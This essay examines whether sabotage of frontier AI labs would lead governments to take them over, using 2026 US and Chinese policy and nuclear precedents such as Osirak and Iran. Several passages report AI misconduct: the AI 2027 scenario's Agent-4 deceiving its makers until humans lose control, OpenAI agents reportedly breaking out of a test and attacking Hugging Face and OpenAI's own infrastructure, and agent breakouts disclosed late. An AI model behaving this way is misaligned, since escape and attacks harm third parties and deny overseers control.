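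- Early in 2027 OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, from the public. About 200 employees know its full abilities, of whom ten work on aligning it with human intentions, along with 50 officials and several Chinese spies. The president rejects nationalization and adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract.
- In February China steals Agent-2's weights. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already sealed off its main site.
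- By May the contract requires security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and sympathizers with AI safety, whom it fears as potential whistleblowers. One spy survives the purge. British testers see nothing, because their agreement covers only models that the company releases.
- In August the government wiretaps employees. It also plans to use the Defense Production Act, if the lead shrinks, to give OpenBrain the data centers of trailing companies, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese ones.
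- In the autumn the safety team finds signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. Somebody leaks their memo, and the public outcry leads the government to set up a joint committee with the company's leaders.

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is two months behind when the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. China later offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The race continues until humans lose control.

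*AI 2027* also has an ending in which the project slows down. The government merges the leading projects, which Hadshar and Davidson advise against, and brings in outside researchers, as Kokotajlo recommends. The researchers help catch the model's deception, and the project goes on to build a superintelligence that obeys the committee, a small group of executives and officials. So even the scenario's safer ending gives a handful of people power over everyone else.

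A story can show how one step might lead to another, but not that governments would take those steps. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each development was the team's best guess at what would come next. But the team considered everything after 2026 much less certain, and in July 2025 it pushed back by a year and a half its median date for AI that can do any coding task as well as the best human engineers. The vote could also plausibly go either way, and the story has an ending for each outcome.

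Kokotajlo's change of mind about openness also complicates the argument about speed. If China and the companies are already racing as hard as they can, putting the work under military command would add little pressure and might even remove some, since American labs would stop racing each other. Hadshar and Davidson think regulators could restrain that domestic race without a merger, though they admit that good regulation is hard and may not happen. The argument about speed is therefore most convincing when someone has to decide whether to stop. A company with evidence of danger can stop and lose money, but officials who have told the country that second place means subjugation would find it much harder.

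### If state control is coming anyway

In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks the argument over whether the state should take control of AI is nearly over, a position he calls "optimistic fatalism". Modern states have taken charge of one dangerous technology after another, from tanks to surveillance, and he cites the dispute over encryption as the best-known exception. Encryption was hard to contain, whereas frontier AI depends on huge data centers, volatile investment and the government's goodwill.

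Leicht also thinks that companies will lose the argument with security officials. If officials ask whether someone might trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, or steal it from a data center, a company can only say that this is unlikely or would take time. That won't satisfy an intelligence officer or an alarmed politician. He points out that OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that officials have begun to limit frontier models to trusted partners and to move AI policy toward the intelligence agencies. The officials have little legal authority for much of this, but the companies go along, partly because they fear something worse and partly because they are worried too.

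Military and intelligence control of AI might last once it is in place, because a government that held the best AI could use it to watch other developers, track chips and widen its lead. Leicht would therefore divide control while it is still forming, between spy agencies and civilian ones, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

His case depends on the state being almost certain to win, which Hadshar and Davidson dispute. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of AI projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the market and both cover their costs. Competition law works against monopolies, and a government can get what it needs through contracts. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post by someone who also expects AI to become far more intelligent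 than people, describes central control as a real danger but argues that legislators and institutions can refuse it.

If Leicht is right, critics who simply oppose state control will have no say in its design, but if he is wrong, those who start designing it may help to bring it about. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if centralization were certain, it would be better to push for a good version early. In the version they sketch, the central project would do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies to adapt and sell. But they wrote in 2024 that they had not seen any plan robust enough to stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become powerful. Forethought has since looked at a project run by several countries as a safer alternative to an American one, according to *Will MacAskill on why AI character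 matters even more than you think*.

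## Government control without a takeover, and the record since 2025

Some forecasters predict soft nationalization, in which Washington keeps adding controls over access, release and security while private investors continue to own the labs. One reason is that seizing the labs would be very hard. Frontier AI already has more than a trillion dollars of private money in it, and some of its developers belong to the largest companies in the world. Taking Google DeepMind away from Google would mean separating the lab from products that depend on its models. Officials might also fear that ending competition among the labs would make the country lose its lead. If reporting duties, contracts and security rules gave officials what they wanted, they would have little reason to take over the labs.

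The government could borrow methods of control from other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and officials could work inside AI labs in the same way. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, but private investors kept their shares. The government could also require approval for large training runs, permits for large numbers of chips, or security clearances for researchers.

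The idea covers such a wide range of measures that a forecast based on it is hard to prove wrong. A duty to report a training run is ordinary regulation, much like the rules for drug makers and airlines, whereas a chief executive chosen by the Pentagon would amount to a takeover. It is more useful to ask which controls governments have adopted and what reasons they gave.

### The case against any government stake

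Adam Thierer rejects even mild forms of nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He uses "soft" nationalization more narrowly than most writers, to mean government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic. These proposals were mostly about who should get the money from AI.

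Thierer argues that societies learn through competition which ideas work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and the market would stagnate. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to every industry. Shareholdings also create a conflict of interest, because a government with a large stake would profit from rapid sales while deciding whether a model was safe to sell.

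His argument is stronger against government ownership than against security rules. Competition alone won't make companies pay for the strongest defenses, and a general law could require those defenses without giving officials a say over research.

### How Beijing steers its companies

Beijing prefers to steer its AI companies rather than seize them, an approach The Cairo Review compares to building an exoskeleton around the industry. State-owned firms invest in computing and form consortia with private developers. The latest five-year plan covers the public purchase of computing services, model evaluation and national monitoring. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy. Beijing lets private firms do the most advanced work but limits foreign travel by some AI staff.

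The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures. Besides war or a crisis over Taiwan, they are:

- A single lab becomes indispensable and resists state guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's. The essay thinks this may be the most important condition.
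- Leading labs move their computing offshore or take foreign capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable.

None of these is foreign sabotage of a Chinese lab, though a war could lead to it. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, party officials inside the companies, compulsory access and control over chips, and formally nationalize a firm only if these measures failed to control it.

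The US and Chinese governments may misread each other's actions. Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let private safety commitments stand in the way of national security. Many American analysts think Chinese labs are effectively nationalized. So state control that stops short of a takeover may still look like a weapons program to the other country, and it might provoke the sabotage that critics of a national project fear.

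### Buying models for the military

The US government loosened its control over AI companies in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office. In July the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gave it influence as a customer.

That influence led to the February 2026 dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses of its models. According to The Cairo Review, the military and Anthropic disagreed about who decides how the military may use a model. The military could argue that a supplier should have no veto over lawful uses, while Anthropic wanted its models used only within limits it had set.

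The supply-chain designation that officials chose is based on a law written to keep adversaries from sabotaging or subverting equipment the military uses. But the dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms and did not start with a threat of foreign attack on the company. The designation therefore helped the government put pressure on an American company over procurement.

The essay lists the military's dependence on private models as one of four triggers for tighter American control, and this case fits it well. In early June, just over three months after the government-wide ban, the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. According to the essay, Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the agency.

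### Testing models before release

Mythos was also an example of another trigger, a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that does this has already conceded the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential to sell like ordinary products.

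The administration withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in late May and issued a slightly modified version soon afterwards. The order rejects licensing and instead lets developers voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a model before release, using classified tests and under promises of confidentiality. Its stated purposes are cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure and American dominance in AI. It responds mainly to fears about what someone could do with a powerful model, rather than fears that the labs could be sabotaged.

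The period may not be voluntary in practice, since several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation before any major launch. Supporters of stronger safety rules still find the order too weak because a company can refuse, while opponents of regulation fear that officials will get used to acting as gatekeepers.

The order has an obvious gap as a check on careless development, because the 30 days come before release and a company could use a stronger model internally for months before the government tested it. Outsiders also can't judge the quality of the tests, because they are classified. According to the essay, keeping evaluations classified "does not seem wise" as AI systems get closer to improving themselves.

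The first serious conflict over release came within weeks. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) attributes this to the US government rather than to a technical or business problem. The Cairo Review describes what appears to be the same episode, a temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

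According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get around its safeguards. They gave no details or evidence. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction.

The stated reason was therefore misuse of a capable model. According to the essay, officials might have had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos, but this is unlikely to have been the main cause. Even if it was, the motive would have been fear of espionage.

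The government had stopped a model that its developer considered ready, which looks like the caution that advocates of state control hope for. But cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision, with no settled way to resolve a disagreement. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision prevented a disaster or was an overreaction to a minor fault. The essay also warns that foreign customers may turn to Chinese models with downloadable weights, because Washington cannot switch those off.

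Washington has since drawn up a broader framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had still not published it in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, they also could not confirm or rule out fear of sabotage as a motive. Congress would also find it hard to object to a rule that its members had not seen.

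### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the name of the Super Intelligence Force, which he launched a few days later, refers to AI in general. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

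An intelligence chief leads the Force, but it only advises the president. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is one of its vice chairs. *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), a White Rabbit Report newsletter that relays Politico's account of the charter, lists the Force's subjects as risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, model standards and overregulation. None of these gives it authority over a company's staff or research.

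The White House wants the Force to keep the United States ahead in the AI race and to protect the public, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), by a former chief AI officer of the NSA. In its first instructions, the Force told the labs to report incidents of AI systems misbehaving and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reported on October 16 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force also set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement, while the president's science advisers began a study of the risks.

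Runaway agents were still on the agenda when the Force met on November 12. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies had disclosed a series of breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. These late disclosures come close to a third trigger on the Cairo Review's list, in which officials learn of an important development too late. Michael spoke of progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble.

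The attacks that worried the Force were mainly by AI systems on the rest of the economy, whereas the case for a takeover starts from attacks on the AI projects themselves. The Force's 120 days end around mid-February 2027, and it can ask for more time. It could still recommend tighter control of the labs.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. The founding memo, quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, calls for American leadership in AI to "be safeguarded against compromise" and names misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that Attorney General Todd Blanche wanted to ensure that the technology was not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad".

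"Compromise" and "manipulated" could include sabotage, such as a rival tampering with a model's weights, and are the closest the government's stated reasons come to it. But the memo's details concern prosecuting people who misuse AI. The task force also has to promote American dominance in AI and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation", so it will not necessarily press companies to slow down.

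The most recent step, which left companies in control of their models, was also a response to what models can do. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies warned that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. They urged industry and government to upgrade their systems faster, because criminals and rival states would eventually have the same capabilities.

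### The recorder at OpenAI

The clearest public case of alleged spying inside an AI company came in autumn 2026. OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*, the FBI arrested an employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, on October 9. OpenAI fired him.

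Prosecutors allege that he planted the device in late September and had looked up executives' calendars and meeting rooms. Someone had used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* identifies the hardware as a small, fairly cheap development board. OpenAI's staff could not read its encrypted storage. A second, similar device turned up in a bag Alfozan had left at the office.

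He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, an offense that applies regardless of who would have listened and carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The reported allegations concern espionage and don't suggest a plan to damage a training run or a building. After the Force's first meeting, Clayton called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable, but did not say that a state was behind this case. He also said that the case "underscores why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". A hidden recorder is a reason to search meeting rooms and vet staff, but it is much less clear why it would be a reason to build AI faster. If officials treat every breach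 as a reason to hurry, espionage could make development less careful even without a government takeover.

It is unclear whether state control would have prevented this. A rule that only citizens with security clearances could work at OpenAI would have kept Alfozan out, but it would also have excluded a large share of the company's best researchers, and some past spies in the United States were citizens with clearances. OpenAI's own security staff found the recorder within days, though a company cannot know how many devices it has missed.

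The arrest has already strengthened calls for scrutiny of foreign employees. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, called the labs' foreign staff and weak federal oversight a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," she said, citing the risk of leaks, including leaks about a company's partners and plans.

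### Proposals to secure the labs

People outside the government have discussed sabotage more openly. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks named Chinese espionage and sabotage as threats to AI labs. It compared the labs to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, and argued that disclosure rules and after-the-fact oversight were far from enough. On this view, the labs are already strategic sites, and the state should stop treating them as ordinary businesses.

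That argument has since moved closer to the mainstream. On November 30, 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher urged Washington in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* to treat the security of frontier labs as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The government could take responsibility for a company's security without running its research, but an agency that sets the security rules may well end up deciding who can work there.

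*After Mythos*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests an arrangement with less risk of that. It proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and data centers, which could volunteer to have the agency look for threats on their systems. It also proposes a small trial of more secure ways to run models. It predicts that rivals will inevitably reach the level of Mythos, and estimates that China is about seven or eight months behind. The arrangement would give companies some of the classified knowledge that Harris and Harris say they lack, though the companies most careless about security might be the least likely to volunteer.

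The November midterm elections could lead to compulsory rules. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, and thinks Congress could require companies to prevent the theft of their model weights before they train more powerful models. Most members of both parties dislike the thefts he suspects, so he considers this one of the easier measures to pass. But overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Trump has opposed binding rules. Such a law could make development more careful by slowing any company that had not secured its work, without taking control away from the company.

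OpenAI has also asked for security requirements, for a different reason. Its paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to make developers, and the firms that host and run AI models, secure the systems they control. The paper cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. These rules would bind OpenAI, but it also has an interest in their design.

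The nearest official parallel to the fear of sabotage is in quantum computing. An FBI-led team that includes the CIA and the NSA protects American quantum research, and ExecutiveGov's *FBI-Led Team Protects Quantum Research From Spies, Hackers* says the team is concerned about attacks on facilities and staff as well as espionage. Michael Massetti, who leads the team, spoke of a future in which a foreign adversary sees one organisation's work as an "existential threat". This is close to the reasoning behind MAIM, in which states sabotage a rival's AI project because they fear what it will produce.

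Even so, the government has not taken over the research. The team looks for weak points, draws up a protection plan for each organisation, and helps it find the means to carry it out, so that scientists can go on with their work. In June 2026 Trump ordered the team to expand. A similar team for AI labs could help protect them against spies, hackers and disloyal insiders without taking command, but it could not protect them from a missile attack.

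## Whether attacks push programs into military hands

The team that protects American quantum research leaves the scientists in charge, so a government can respond to a threat of sabotage without taking over. Anyone who expects a takeover of AI projects has to explain why officials would not stop there. The explanation has five steps:

1. Officials come to believe that a rival can damage an AI project and is willing to do it.
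2. The company cannot protect the project with its own money and staff.
3. Better protection depends on secret intelligence about how the rival attacks.
4. Only people with security clearances may use that intelligence, so the company has to vet its staff and guard its sites to the state's standard.
5. The agency that grants the clearances and guards the buildings comes to decide who works on the project, what they work on and when they may release it.

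### Where the chain can break

Analysts disagree about whether rivals would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM, the theory that states will sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They write that spies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI work, and cyber commands need little to prepare attacks on its data centers, because both do such things even when the stakes are low. Frontier data centers are hard to hide underground because they are so large and hot. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

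Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a government would carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so leaders in Beijing might rather risk American dominance than try to cripple an American project. The victim could also rebuild its data centers or move its training elsewhere. These doubts apply best to missiles and large, open cyberattacks. A rival that quietly corrupts a training run risks much less, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could prove who did it.

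AI companies need the state's help mainly against hostile intelligence services, but the state can share what it knows and leave them in charge. American nuclear power plants work this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells their owners how strong an attacking force they must be able to repel, shares the details only with vetted plant staff, and stages mock attacks to test the defenses. The owners hire the guards and run the reactors. Under the commission's rules, owners need not defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States. That leaves the job to the government, which has not taken over the plants as a result.

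Controlling access to a project also does not give an agency control over its research. An agency that can refuse clearances has strong leverage over an AI company, because many of the company's best researchers are foreign. But it needs a contract, a statute or the company's consent to make the company retrain a model or delay a release. The last step in the chain, from controlling access to controlling research, is therefore the weakest, unless the company already depends on the state for money, chips or electricity.

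Wildeford and Delaney describe another possible response, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard for rivals to judge. This would require much more secrecy and probably more state control. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals would see drastic hardening as proof of hostile intentions. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, predicts strong incentives for extreme secrecy and counterespionage, like those of the Cold War.

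All of these are predictions. States have attacked one another's nuclear programs several times, though, and what the victims did next gives some evidence.

### Iraq before and after Osirak

In 1975 Iraq agreed to buy a research reactor, usually called Osirak, from France. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it had started running. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the site, and French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, according to Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. He thinks the French would have noticed and cut off the fuel.

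The program changed a great deal after the strike:

| | Before June 1981 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Foreign technicians and inspectors at the main site | A hidden weapons program, while Iraq stayed in the treaty to avoid suspicion |
| Control | The state's Atomic Energy Commission | The same commission at first, then the ministry for military industry in the late 1980s |
| Staff | About 400 scientists | About 7,000 |
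| Budget | $400 million | $10 billion |

The staff and budget figures come from Reiter and are shaky. His two sources for them are Jafar Dhia Jafar, who came to run the program, and Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam Hussein's son-in-law called a "professional liar" and whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his experiences. The program certainly grew, but perhaps by less than Reiter reports.

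Saddam had imprisoned Jafar in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981 he brought him back, told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and set the goal of secretly building a weapon. KGB officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, disguise the heat they gave off, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion so the rest of the building would survive. But much of the uranium enrichment work stayed at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood, which worried the staff there, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

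Historians disagree about how much of this the strike caused. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to conclude that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route to a bomb. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". Yet Saddam had said publicly in 1975 that buying the reactors was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter also reports, again relying on Hamza, that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. Saddam therefore wanted a bomb before the strike, but the organisation and money came after it.

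American officials were unsure at the time how the raid had affected Iraq's nuclear ambitions. A State Department assessment from August 1981, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), said the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in acquiring a weapon. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, called the raid a significant setback that probably had not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

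The strike may also have made the staff more willing to build a weapon. Imad Khadduri, who worked on the program, says that Iraqi scientists didn't trust Saddam with a nuclear weapon and refused to make one until the bombing made them angry enough to agree, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. Khadduri has a reason to remember his own early work as peaceful, and Reiter thinks that he overstates this. But the effect is plausible. Many AI researchers dislike military work, and an attack that killed or threatened their colleagues might similarly persuade some of them to accept it.

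The move into military industry came much later and had a different cause. Saddam already had the final say in 1981. According to the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Iraq hid his role from the IAEA until after the 1991 Gulf War. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to Get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer's summary of her later book in War on the Rocks, reports that the leading scientists promised Saddam in 1985 that they would achieve a breakthrough by 1990. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and they blamed an agency led by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons program. Kamil's ministry for military industry supervised Iraq's weapons of mass destruction programs in the late 1980s, according to exportcontrols.info.

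A secret program began within months of the attack, but the military-industry ministry became involved only about six years later, when the scientists could no longer hide delays. Saddam's attention to the program was also inconsistent. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) that the strike strengthened Saddam's commitment to the bomb, but that the war with Iran and threats to his own rule took priority.

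That war makes it harder to isolate the effect of the Israeli strike, since the war and the strike both helped to end Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms. Earlier attacks on the same project did not lead Iraq to hide it. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions in France that damaged the reactor cores before delivery, and Iraq and France continued the project. In September 1980 Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha and hit only secondary buildings. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying that the site was unsafe, but some French technicians stayed. Iraq ended this openness only after it lost the reactor, which was the part of the program that foreigners could watch.

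Secrecy slowed Iraq's nuclear work, according to research by Braut-Hegghammer cited in Carpenter and Grufman's *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (2011), but it also protected the program. The Arms Control Association recounts that the American-led coalition that bombed Iraq in 1991 did not know the full extent of the enrichment work and missed significant parts of it, which inspectors later destroyed. A government that expected more strikes on its AI projects would have the same reason to hide them.

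### Iran

Iran started hiding its nuclear work before most of the known attacks on it. Reiter writes that Iran, like Iraq and North Korea, learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal its nuclear sites. It put the enrichment halls at Natanz underground and built another plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Western governments exposed Fordow in 2009. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a probably American and Israeli computer worm that had wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012.

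These attacks did not end Iran's cooperation with inspectors. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its enrichment and give the IAEA far more access. Fields notes that the agency was still certifying Iran's compliance when President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Sanctions relief evidently mattered more to Iran than its grievance over sabotage.

Iran became less open after later attacks. Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the most prominent figure in its past weapons work, in November 2020. Within days the parliament passed a law to increase enrichment and restrict inspections, and in February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors extra access. That April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and the same week Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. But the United States had already left the nuclear agreement and restored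 sanctions, and Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019. The killing and the explosion probably hastened steps that hardliners already wanted.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States then struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In early July Iran passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA and required the Supreme National Security Council to approve any further inspection. Inspectors returned to a few sites, including the Bushehr power station, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume more inspections. Iran abandoned the agreement after European governments restored United Nations sanctions and the IAEA's board demanded access. When the United States and Israel attacked again in late February 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants and could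 not say where roughly 440 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent had gone.

This is the clearest example of an attack giving a security body more control over access. It does not show the state or the military gaining control over research, because the Iranian state had run the program from the beginning and Fakhrizadeh was an officer in the Revolutionary Guards. But secrecy increased. The attack was meant to remove the danger, and outsiders now know less than they did before it about a stockpile that could fuel several bombs.

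### Programs that ended or stayed civilian

Syria did not rebuild the suspected nuclear reactor that Israel destroyed in September 2007. The IAEA later judged that the building, in the Syrian desert, was very likely a reactor, and American officials said that North Korea had helped to build it. Syria flattened the ruins, denied that there had been a reactor, and let inspectors visit the site in 2008. Civil war broke out in 2011, and President Assad's government fell in 2024.

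One reason may be that Syria depended on foreign help and had little expertise to start again with. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 *International Security* policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, proposes, as a plausible hypothesis, that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. States with little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to rebuild, whereas those that have mastered the technology can recover quickly and may try harder. For programs in between, the results are mixed.

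If it holds for AI, the leading developers would count as advanced programs. Their researchers would keep what they know after a strike, and a company can store copies of its model weights in several places. Chips are harder to replace, especially for a Chinese company under American export controls.

Syria may also have kept quiet because Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018, which let Assad pretend that nothing important had happened. A government whose AI project suffers a deniable act of sabotage could also keep quiet, and may prefer to fix the problem discreetly rather than publicly take over the project.

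The German army handed most of its uranium research to civilian bodies in 1942, after concluding that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the plant at Vemork that supplied heavy water for Germany's reactor experiments, and American bombers struck it that November. The army did not take the research back. Officials who thought the work would not decide the war had little reason to put it under military command, even when the enemy was attacking it.

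### Why the US Army took over the bomb

The Army took over the American atomic project in 1942, although no enemy had attacked it. The project's secrecy began before Army control, when physicists agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on nuclear fission. University laboratories did the research under contract to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush.

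By early 1942 Bush thought the work had outgrown his agency. The next stage required huge factories, and the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to buy land, hire builders and obtain scarce materials in wartime. In March President Roosevelt wrote to Bush that he did not object to handing the work to the War Department, provided it could ensure absolute secrecy. He also stressed that speed was essential, because both men feared Germany would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved the plan in June, the Army set up the Manhattan District in August, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September.

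The main reasons were therefore scale and speed, with secrecy as a condition. The threat was that a rival might win, which is closer to the fear of Chinese superintelligence than of Chinese sabotage. The need for construction applies least to AI, because AI companies can already pay for and build their own data centers, whereas private investors had put very little into nuclear fission by 1942. A government might still have to step in if power, land or chips ran short, but the cause would then be the shortage rather than an attack.

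The Army also did not need to employ everyone. Groves planned to commission the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, as military officers. Some of the physicists he needed objected, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract instead. Groves still controlled the site, its security and its purpose. In January 1947 the Army handed the whole enterprise to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which kept most of it secret as the rivalry with the Soviet Union grew.

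### Few cases, and all of them state-run

These cases are limited evidence about a private AI company. In her brief, Braut-Hegghammer counts "arguably only three" discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure, at Vemork, Osirak and the Syrian site, excluding covert action and bombing in wider wars. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, also finds attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare. According to Carpenter and Grufman, Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq's case was unique and should not be used to predict the effects of a strike on another country.

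The effect of an attack is also hard to isolate because attackers choose their targets. Israel bombed Osirak because it already suspected Iraq of wanting a bomb, so some of the secrecy that followed might have happened without the strike. Reiter considers this possibility and thinks the strike probably brought the secret program forward, but this can't be tested.

The biggest difference from company-run AI projects is that a state ran every one of the attacked programs before the attack. These governments usually reacted to sabotage by hiding more and giving outsiders less access, but their history is not evidence of whether an attack would lead a government to take control from a company.

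### Drones over data centers

The closest thing to that test came in 2026, when private data centers came under attack in a war. On March 1, a day after the United States and Israel began their new campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Banks and other businesses in the region lost service. Amazon advised its customers there to move their work to data centers outside the region.

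These sites sold ordinary cloud computing and were not known for training frontier models, so the strikes are weak evidence about what a government would do if someone destroyed a leading AI project. The company responded first, shifting work elsewhere to spread the risk. Protecting the buildings from more drones required air defenses, but shooting down drones over a data center gives a government no say over who works inside it. The US government introduced its main AI controls later in the year in response to misuse, cyberattacks and runaway agents.

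Iranian media said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported the American military. The claim may have been wartime propaganda, but enemies have more reason to strike companies that serve the other side's armed forces. If AI companies do more military work, they may attract attacks that officials would then cite as a reason to take them over.

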